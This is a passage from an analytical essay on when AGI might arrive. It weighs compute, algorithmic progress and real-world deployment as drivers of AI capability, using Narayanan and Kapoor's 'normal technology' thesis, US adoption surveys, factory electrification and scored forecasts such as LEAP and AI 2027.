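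Hardware trends can enter the model through prices. *The Bass Model*, another technical note, describes an extended version in which a 1% price cut speeds up adoption by a percentage that the forecaster estimates. Cheaper chips could therefore speed up AI adoption, but in this version they do not change the ceiling on adoption.

Very early growth can also make adoption look faster than it is. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and many people cite this as proof that AI spreads unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those users were curious people trying an app they had heard a lot about, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. Average growth had dropped from 50 million users a month to about 8 million.

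The model also has a more basic limit. It describes adoption from the day a product goes on sale, so it can predict how AGI would spread but takes the date of AGI's arrival as given. An adoption forecast can help predict that date only if the use of earlier AI systems helps developers build later ones.

### Electric motors in old factories

The best-known example of a long delay between a working technology and its economic effects is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half about two decades later.

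Steam-powered factories had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this meant building new factories while the old ones were still profitable. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the rise to the spread of electric motors.

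In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a 2025 talk, Narayanan uses factory electrification to show that a technology's spread can require changes to organisations and business models. The slowest part of electrification was waiting for buildings and engines to wear out, which has no close equivalent for AI because a company can subscribe to a system in minutes. But changing who does what and who is responsible for mistakes may still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are obvious.

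The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A sufficiently capable AI system might help a company reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do for a factory. How far David's delay applies to AI therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes.

The history of electrification also provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Electric motors worked long before most factories had them, and owners' slowness to rebuild delayed the benefits of electricity without delaying its invention. This is evidence that a technology's effects can lag decades behind its abilities, which is consistent with a forecast of AGI in 2028.

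### How much Americans use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely with the survey question. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, asked adults whether they had ever used generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Wham, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, 2026). A two-year study by Gallup and two partner organisations asked employees about weekly use (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults about how much time AI saves them (*AI and Time at Work*, 2026). Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* uses repeated surveys of people aged 18 to 64 and also estimates the share of working time in which people use AI.

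| What the survey measured in the US | Share | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used generative AI | 75% | Published November | Wham |
| People aged 18–64 who use it | 60.8% | August | Harvard University |
| Workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% | Summer | Lazer and colleagues |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August | Harvard University |
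| Adults who use it every day | 30% | Published November | Wham |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Published October | Chalfant |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August | Harvard University |
| Work hours saved by it | 2.1% | August | Harvard University |

Three quarters of adults have tried generative AI, but workers use it for only about 5.3% of their working hours. About 40.5% of workers use it at work. If they work average hours, they use it for about 13% of their working time (5.3 ÷ 40.5), or about five hours in a 40-hour week, and save about two hours.

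Workers differ widely around these averages. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, the 9% of workers who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. Estimates of how well AI suits each occupation and task explain only some of the variation in adoption. Many people who could use AI for their work therefore don't, even though others in very similar jobs do.

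US adoption figures are too uneven for a forecaster to tell whether AI will end up being used in 20% of work hours or 80%. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the tracker's figures for the share of workers who used it for work, which were 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. By August that share had fallen to 40.5%, and the share of work hours had fallen from 6.3% to 5.3%. Summer holidays may explain part of the drop. LEAP forecasts that AI will assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, which would require the share of work hours to multiply by roughly 1.3 to 1.4 each year, if the two measures are comparable.

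Researchers also disagree about whether this adoption is fast. The tracker's builders calculate that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier version of this comparison because computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for little or no money, and because the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology. They wrote that, depending on the measure, generative AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

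People may also not use AI's newest abilities even when they have access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in September 2025 that, almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

### From invention to diffusion

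Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), distinguishes four stages of technological change: invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (decisions to use the products) and diffusion (wider change in organisations, laws and habits). The next table combines examples and measures from Narayanan's slides with obstacles that he and Kapoor have described.

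| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | A typical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Experiments on whether users work better | Products are capable but unreliable |
| Adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys of users | People need time to learn |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms change slowly |

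The legal journal Jotwell's review of the essay explains that nobody can speed up innovation and diffusion just by buying more Nvidia chips. The simplest form of the argument is that AI's effects will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised in September 2025 that they predict slow effects for this reason, not because they expect abilities to "hit a wall". They added that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their argument.

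But they have also made a stronger claim, which matters much more for the date of AGI. Narayanan writes in his slides that "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 analysis of the essay, describes the claim as a loop in which the early stages can advance only with feedback from the later ones. Each improvement in AI would then have to wait until people were widely using the previous one.

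Suppose AGI is *n* generations of AI away, each generation takes *b* years to build, and developers then need *d* years of use to learn enough for the next. The total wait is

*T = n × (b + d)*

If reaching AGI takes five generations of AI, each requiring half a year of building and three years of use, it will take 17.5 years. Chips that halved the building time would save only 15 months. If each generation needed just three months of use, AGI would take less than four years, and the same chips would cut the wait by a third. AGI could therefore arrive slowly or quickly even if AI must learn from use. A forecaster needs to know how much use each generation requires, which depends on what developers get from that use. This could be data, access to an organisation's knowledge, or money.

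### Data and corrections from users

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of an ability that needed real-world use to develop. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for further improvements. Second Thoughts traces the development of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, over 20 years. As of the analysis in 2025, Waymo still did not offer its service on freeways or in snow. Chris Urmson, who once led the Google project, had hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes Urmson's later estimate that they would arrive on the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years".

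DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned far more quickly. It started with the rules of chess and improved only by playing against itself. According to Second Thoughts, it became better than any human player in three hours. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that AlphaZero also quickly learned to beat the best specialised programs for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

The rules of chess simulate the game perfectly, so a computer can play millions of games, record who won each one, and harm nobody by losing. No set of rules describes everything that happens on a road, and a mistake there can kill someone. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay in self-driving cars to the many unusual situations that arise in driving. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another, a problem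 that nobody is likely to have simulated beforehand.

A developer might need many users to collect enough examples of rare situations. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in every million miles, and engineers need 30 examples to teach a car to handle it. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take about eight years to collect them, while a fleet of 3,000 would take 100 days. Faster chips would not help either fleet find the examples sooner.

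In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra points out a further delay. Besides waiting for the data, developers have to find people willing to use a system that still makes mistakes. Narayanan thinks the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between AI products. A tool that writes research reports can be useful despite its mistakes, because the reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a shopping agent that makes mistakes wastes someone's money.

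Testing a system before use can miss serious flaws, as happened with a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers may therefore not know how capable a system is until people use it. This uncertainty could delay a confident announcement of AGI, as could difficulty building a capable system in the first place.

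The need for user data limits chatbots and coding agents less than it limits cars. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies can now add a new ability to a product used by hundreds of millions of people almost instantly. They rightly say that this is not diffusion, since most of those people may ignore it. But developers can learn from a new ability's mistakes before most people use it. A few thousand lawyers who use an AI system every day could produce a large record of its errors, even if nearly all other lawyers refused to use it. The delay therefore depends on how long it takes to find enough heavy users, and the surveys suggest that there are already many.

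Recent figures also make it hard to believe that AI's abilities depend on *wide* use. The share of American workers who used generative AI at work was about the same in August 2026 as in November 2025. Over roughly the same period, the best models' time horizon on METR's tests rose from hours to about a working week. Part of that rise may come from METR's new tasks, and programmers may have used AI much more even though the overall share did not rise. Still, AI's software ability improved considerably without a comparable rise in the share of workers using it.

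### What organisations know but do not write down

New employees have to learn things that no document contains, such as which customers need careful handling or which official procedures are ignored in practice. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of organisations' knowledge is tacit, so developers cannot train AI on it by collecting text. Firms also keep valuable information as trade secrets, and privacy and security rules restrict access to more of it.

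The essay uses the American bar exam to show how a test can miss this kind of knowledge. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models can memorise, and measures much less of the skill lawyers use with clients. Contractors took far longer to fix problems in METR's software than METR's own maintainers did, which shows how much familiarity with one organisation can help.

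A system could make up for this by learning on the job, as a new employee does. But according to AI Snake Oil's 2025 essay on AGI, models could not acquire lasting skills from experience without further training. If a user helped a model work out how to use an unfamiliar software library, the next user with the same problem would have to give it the same help. The essay describes learning on the job as an open research problem.

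If researchers solve that problem in a laboratory, tacit knowledge will slow the use of AGI more than its invention. Each company would have to give the system access to its files and meetings, and perhaps some months to learn. But people would reasonably call the system AGI before it had learned any one company's habits, just as they would say a skilled engineer has general intelligence on the first day at a new firm. If researchers do not solve the problem in a laboratory, developers will have to collect examples from inside many kinds of organisation, and progress towards AGI will depend on how quickly those organisations give them access.

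Developers can get some of this knowledge without waiting for an entire industry to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe OpenAI engineers who work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about where to apply pesticide. A developer could learn a lot from a few such partners in each field. But each field requires a separate effort, and companies may refuse to share what gives them an advantage over competitors.

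It is less likely to work for knowledge that nobody has yet, because some of that knowledge can come only from experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the medical researcher shows this obstacle. If a definition of AGI included such discoveries, the date of AGI's arrival would depend on which experiments societies allow. But most definitions require only that a system do the work as well as skilled people, who face the same limits.

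### Revenue that pays for compute

Users can also contribute to AGI by paying for AI, even if developers learn nothing from how people use it. Revenue pays for chips and researchers, and investors fund both in advance because they expect more revenue.

Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much products matter to AI companies' research. Cotra thinks the companies' main goal is a fully general system and that they do just enough work on products to keep investors interested. Narayanan agrees that this is their strategy, but thinks they have had to put far more effort into products than they hoped. Narayanan and Kapoor later interpreted GPT-5 as an example of this, a model meant to be easier to use rather than much more capable. On either view, a company with no customers would eventually run out of money for compute.

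The effect on the date can be large. If spending grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.5, physical compute takes about five years to grow a thousandfold. If investors instead stopped paying in advance, and spending grew by a factor of only about 1.35 a year, in line with LEAP's forecast for work hours, compute would double each year and take ten years. Algorithmic progress would shorten both periods, but less in the slow case if it depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

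But revenue need not grow in line with work hours. An AI system that does a week's work in an afternoon can sell for more than a chatbot that drafts emails, and a few companies may buy a lot of it. Investors can also keep paying before customers do, as they have in the current boom in capital spending. AGI therefore depends on adoption for revenue mainly if investors lose patience, or if budgets become so large that only a big part of the economy could repay them. Adoption's effect on revenue hardly matters for a forecast that reaches AGI by 2028, but it could matter more than the price of chips for one that needs another decade of rapidly growing budgets.

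### Skills that a laboratory can teach

Critics of the stronger claim doubt that most abilities resemble driving. In programming and mathematics, automatic checks can often replace feedback from users. Second Thoughts notes that people who expect AGI soon often cite software as an example. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 show how far an ability can go without anything like a fleet of cars on the road. But a program can pass every automatic test and still be hard for others to maintain or fail to do what the customer needed, and most jobs include some work that automatic tests can't fully check.

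Cotra's more ambitious reply is that skills may transfer from these fields to others. Perhaps ten million attempts at video games would reduce the number of real examples an AI lawyer needs from ten million to 10,000. A developer might need most of a country's lawyers to supply ten million examples but could get 10,000 from a few big firms. Transfer would make *d* in the formula for the total wait much shorter, but not zero.

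People are the best evidence that such transfer is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours of practice because of what they already know about objects, other people and danger. Waymo's 20 years could therefore be due as much to how poorly earlier AI systems learned as to the difficulty of driving. Cotra suggests that AI lacks a few specific abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If it acquired them, it might become more reliable in many fields at once.

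Narayanan was sceptical in 2025 but named evidence that would count against the speed limit. The most convincing evidence would be a real-world ability developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to a client. An agent that could shop reliably but was far too slow and expensive to sell would also be "super convincing", since Narayanan expected costs to fall. At the time, Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that more compute alone would make agents reliable.

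Narayanan often tests new models by playing rock-paper-scissors and having the model go first, so the user sees its choice and wins every time. When asked why the user kept winning, one model answered that the user must be good at reading robot minds. It failed to account for the rule that players choose at the same time, which is impossible when they type in turns. Narayanan's intuition was that better reasoning would not make up for such a poor grasp of context. The models are now old and a single game is weak evidence, but the example shows the kind of knowledge that may not transfer.

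Another reply is that if developers can automate their own research, the most important users of AI already work inside the laboratory. A company can give its researchers a new model on the day it is ready, see where it fails, and correct it without persuading any outside customer to adopt it. Cotra worries that companies will put most of their effort into automating research and neglect products such as personal assistants, because the improved AI could build those products more easily later. The rest of the world might then see little change until quite late.

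Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They wrote in 2025 that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves it. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said it would be "really strong evidence" if AI companies were letting their own systems run teams, buy supplies and handle large sums of money. METR's study of Anthropic is about the speed of research, not this kind of delegation, but it suggests that use inside a company can improve AI without decades of adoption outside it.

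They also think much of AI research is harder to automate than the tests imply. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) accepts that agents make progress on research tasks with easily checked results, but argues that this does not extend to deciding what to investigate and what the results mean. If open-ended research needs judgement that AI cannot learn from automatic checks, laboratories can still have human experts grade its work. Collecting that feedback is slow and expensive, but it requires hundreds of specialists rather than public adoption.

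Of the three routes, data from users and access to organisations' knowledge give the best reasons to expect delay in particular fields, especially where mistakes are dangerous or the knowledge is private. They give weaker reasons to expect delay in every field. If AGI is defined as covering nearly every office occupation, its arrival date depends heavily on the slowest fields, so even if the stronger claim is wrong about programming, it could be right about enough other fields to mean a delay of years.

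### The position of Narayanan and Kapoor in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan launched a research organisation called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) summarises STABL's outlook in four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI's abilities will. The third is that institutions such as professions and governments are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defences against AI's risks, and that the most neglected is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover.

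Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who want to fit AI into existing institutions. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. They treat this as a reason to ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

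Almost all of this is about AI's effects. None of the four theses includes the stronger claim that AI has to learn through deployment. The drug example assumes that the ability comes first and that trials delay its benefits. A laboratory could build a system that outperforms skilled people at most cognitive work in 2028, and hospitals could still take until the 2040s to reorganise around it.

Kapoor and colleagues' view of AI's abilities bears more directly on AGI's date. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents produce research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. A growing gap would make dates based on benchmark trends too early, as Naam also argues. But better training methods might close the gap without wider adoption, and the agents' failure does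 not show which is needed.

Narayanan's earlier statements did imply a later date. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan expected a world in which AI runs companies to emerge gradually over decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets these comments as a prediction of steady progress towards AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades. By July 2026 Narayanan was attaching a condition, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and that even then no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

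If AGI has to do most economically valuable work in practice, this position implies a wait of decades. AI Snake Oil's essay adds that until AI is in use everywhere, nobody will know whether it could do all that work, so it might be impossible to confirm sooner that a system meets even a definition based on ability. But if careful trials in a sample of workplaces are enough to confirm that ability, the position is compatible with AGI in the next few years. In 2027, a company could start selling a system that met LEAP's definition, and all four theses could still be true.

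## Evidence that separates the explanations

Developers' compute, the efficiency of their methods and the use of AI have all grown quickly for years. Because they grew together, any of them can look like the cause of AI's rising abilities, and past trends alone will not show which one determines how fast those abilities rise. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one changes and the others do not, or where they differ between developers or fields.

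| Case | If hardware sets the pace | If algorithms set the pace | If deployment sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers have equal compute | Their models are about equally able | The developer with better methods leads until others copy them | The developer with more users, or better access to real work, leads |
| Chip supply grows more slowly | Progress slows in every field | Progress slows only as far as research needs chips | Progress slows only if dearer AI means less use |
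| A model stays inside a laboratory | Later models improve as fast as before | Later models improve as fast as before | Improvement slows, most of all where AI needs real-world feedback |
| Answers in a field are hard to check | Ability rises with compute, as elsewhere | Ability lags until someone finds a way to train it | Ability rises where people use AI heavily and lags elsewhere |

Some of these predictions overlap. Rapid progress by models that are never used outside the laboratory would count against the deployment explanation, but would not show whether hardware or algorithms matter more. If researchers need chips to test new algorithms, a chip shortage that slowed progress would not show that hardware matters more than algorithms.

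### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts that he and others had made over the previous 18 months. He had made some of them as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
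| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annual rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

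Every quantity that changed did so faster than forecast. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too slow by more than three years, and his programming forecast by more than one year. The common forecast for the time horizon was too slow by about eight months, and the superforecasters' revenue forecast by at least five months.

Converting the gap in the share of work into months requires a growth rate. Going from 4% at the end of 2025 to LEAP's forecast of 18% by 2030 takes growth of about 35% a year. At that rate, the actual 5.7% was 14 months ahead of schedule. But Harvard University's tracker put the share of work hours at 5.3% in August 2026. If the two figures are comparable, the lead had shrunk to about three months, so forecasts of use at work may turn out to be the most accurate of the set.

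The FrontierMath comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A model cannot reliably get credit for a question whose official answer is wrong, so some of the later rise may come from the corrections. The corrections could not explain most of the rise, since the score had already passed Todd's end-of-2026 figure a year early.

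Forecasters underestimated the pace of progress even when they had very recent data. In spring 2026, when the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. The median expert had expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030.

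Todd traces his early errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated each percentage point on a test as equal progress, although a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake concerns chips, algorithms or use. The heads of AI companies, who expected fast progress to continue, were only slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

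The correct forecast about GDP is weak evidence for any explanation, because almost everyone expected little change by 2026, including people who expect AGI by 2030.

### Good test forecasts, disputed dates

A different group predicted AI test scores much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates forecasts by 421 people, most fairly junior in AI, who answered a survey early that year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

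| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annual rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
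| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters came close on most tests but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from there, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

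Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the tests than those who expected them later. This is likely because, as Epoch AI suggests, people who expect AGI later may predict the same test scores as everyone else but think the scores mean less. The disagreement between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, is largely about how much benchmarks reveal. A forecaster can therefore predict every benchmark correctly for a year without giving much evidence about when AGI will arrive.

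### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. It contains enough dated numbers for its predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. When Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August, they got 70% to 90%.

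The results differ by kind:

- **Compute** was mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the largest training run, because Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had gone much beyond GPT-4.5.
- **Ability** was mixed. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. Time horizons kept pace with the trajectory that the forecasters' model implied, but ran at two thirds of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
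- **Revenue** was ahead. OpenAI reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap was much wider, since the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion and Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.
- **AI's help with research** was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.
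- **Public attention and politics** went worst. The survey measure of public concern hardly moved, and China does not appear to have merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

Compute grew on schedule while ability fell somewhat behind, but this is weak evidence against forecasting from hardware. The scenario also relied on an assumption about how much ability each increase in compute would bring, and the shortfall may only mean that this assumption was too generous. The revenue result is harder to reconcile with the idea that use always trails ability by years. At least among companies that pay for AI, use grew faster than the scenario predicted, while test scores rose more slowly.

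The forecasters graded their own predictions, and their overall score depends on the method they used. Weighting every prediction equally raised the February average from about 65% to 75%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic would probably raise the grade for AI's help with research.

### Mathematics in 2026

Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. That would be 28 years before the AI researchers' median forecast of about 2054 for a problem of that rank.

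LEAP's panel was asked an easier question and did better, but not by much. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the spread, from 81% in the most confident quarter of experts to 30% in the least confident. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years works out at about 6% a year:

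*1 − (1 − 0.6)^(1/15) = 0.059*

The forecast from the most confident quarter of forecasters implies about a 10% chance of a solution each year, and the forecast from the least confident quarter implies about 2%. So even the optimists would have been surprised by a solution within about a year. Todd had given a 7% chance of one by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected something close to the actual pace. The critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

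Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how AI resolved a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove without success. Brian judged the solution good enough to publish in a specialist journal. Ability on test questions carried over to research, in a field where people had good reason to doubt that it would.

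AI's success at mathematical proofs is strong evidence against the claim that every advanced ability has to develop through wide use. AI learned to write proofs without a large body of customers correcting its mistakes, whereas Waymo improved its cars using feedback from riders and experience on roads. This success is much weaker evidence about whether hardware or algorithms drove the progress, because developers had spent heavily on both. Mathematics is also the easiest ability to train in a laboratory, since a computer can check a formal proof. AI still does poorly at designing evaluations and writing research papers, where only an expert can judge the result. That may be because AI needs experience of real research, but it could equally be because nobody has yet found a good way to train such skills in a laboratory.

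### Older forecasts of computing and of its effects

Eighteen months is a short period, and most of the recent forecasters were responding to the same few products. Older forecasts cover decades. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication had come true, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright thought this was because computing already had steady trends of rising performance and falling cost in 1967.

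Albright had eight experts rate each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) puts the overall success rate at about 45%. Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90% to 95%. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst forecasts.

Albright's result compares computing with other technologies, not computers' performance with their use. One of the four best-rated items on the whole list was the "pervasive business use of computers", a forecast of adoption. But some technologies worked and still found no market. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) gives the example of automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible by then but people did not want them.

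Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They counted a forecast as correct if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. They did not require wide adoption, which depends on wars and politics, because they wanted to judge the technology separately. Forecasts about sensing and information still did better than forecasts about weapons, vehicles and armour, so computing's advantage is not just that people adopt it more readily.

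Two other studies address the effects of technology more directly. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that Americans predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It counted a forecast as successful if the timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could be wrong by up to three years.

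| Study | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Computing and communication: about 80% | Each other field: under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | Information technology: 87% | Physical technology: 65% |
| Wise | Changes in technology | Effects of technology |
| Mullins, by subject | Technology: 37% | Economy: 18% |
| Mullins, by method | Quantitative trends: 48% | Expert opinion: 16% |

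The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because Mullins required the right date, while Kott and Perconti only asked whether something existed by 2020. Mullins's rows also overlap. Only 10% of the economic forecasts used quantitative methods, so the methods used may explain why they failed. All the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 document. Still, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that quantitative methods did better, in a separate set of forecasts.

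Ray Kurzweil's record is harder to use because the result depends on who grades it. Kurzweil rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. An independent check on the forum LessWrong, *Kurzweil's predictions*, criticises him for reading nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Thirty-four volunteers each assessed up to 105 of his predictions for 2019 and judged more than half of them strongly wrong, a worse result than for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) considers whether he predicts the right developments but too early, in which case his score would rise with time.

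In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil calls his graphs of exponential trends perhaps his most important predictions and says that they stayed on course. His predictions about the economy were less accurate. The New Atlantis cites his claim that by 2009 cheaper computing would have brought continued economic expansion and falling prices in industries well beyond computing, but the world was in a deep recession that year.

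Computing forecasts have a better record than most, but people can still get them wrong when they rely on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Both groups underestimated progress on several AI tests, the superforecasters more than the experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They also forecast hardware prices and spending on training. Hadshar, writing with the institute, found that some of those forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023, even though the forecasters had more information than Cotra, who had made hers two years earlier. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* predicted that both Cotra and the tournament forecasters would be wrong about how much computing a dollar of hardware would provide in 2025, but that Cotra would be closer.

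The recent results only partly fit the older pattern. As before, compute was close to forecast, and public attention and politics were hard to predict. But forecasts of revenue and mathematics were further off than forecasts of the use of AI at work. Quantities that change slowly are easier to forecast over a year or two, whether they measure technology or its use.

### Models that stay inside a laboratory

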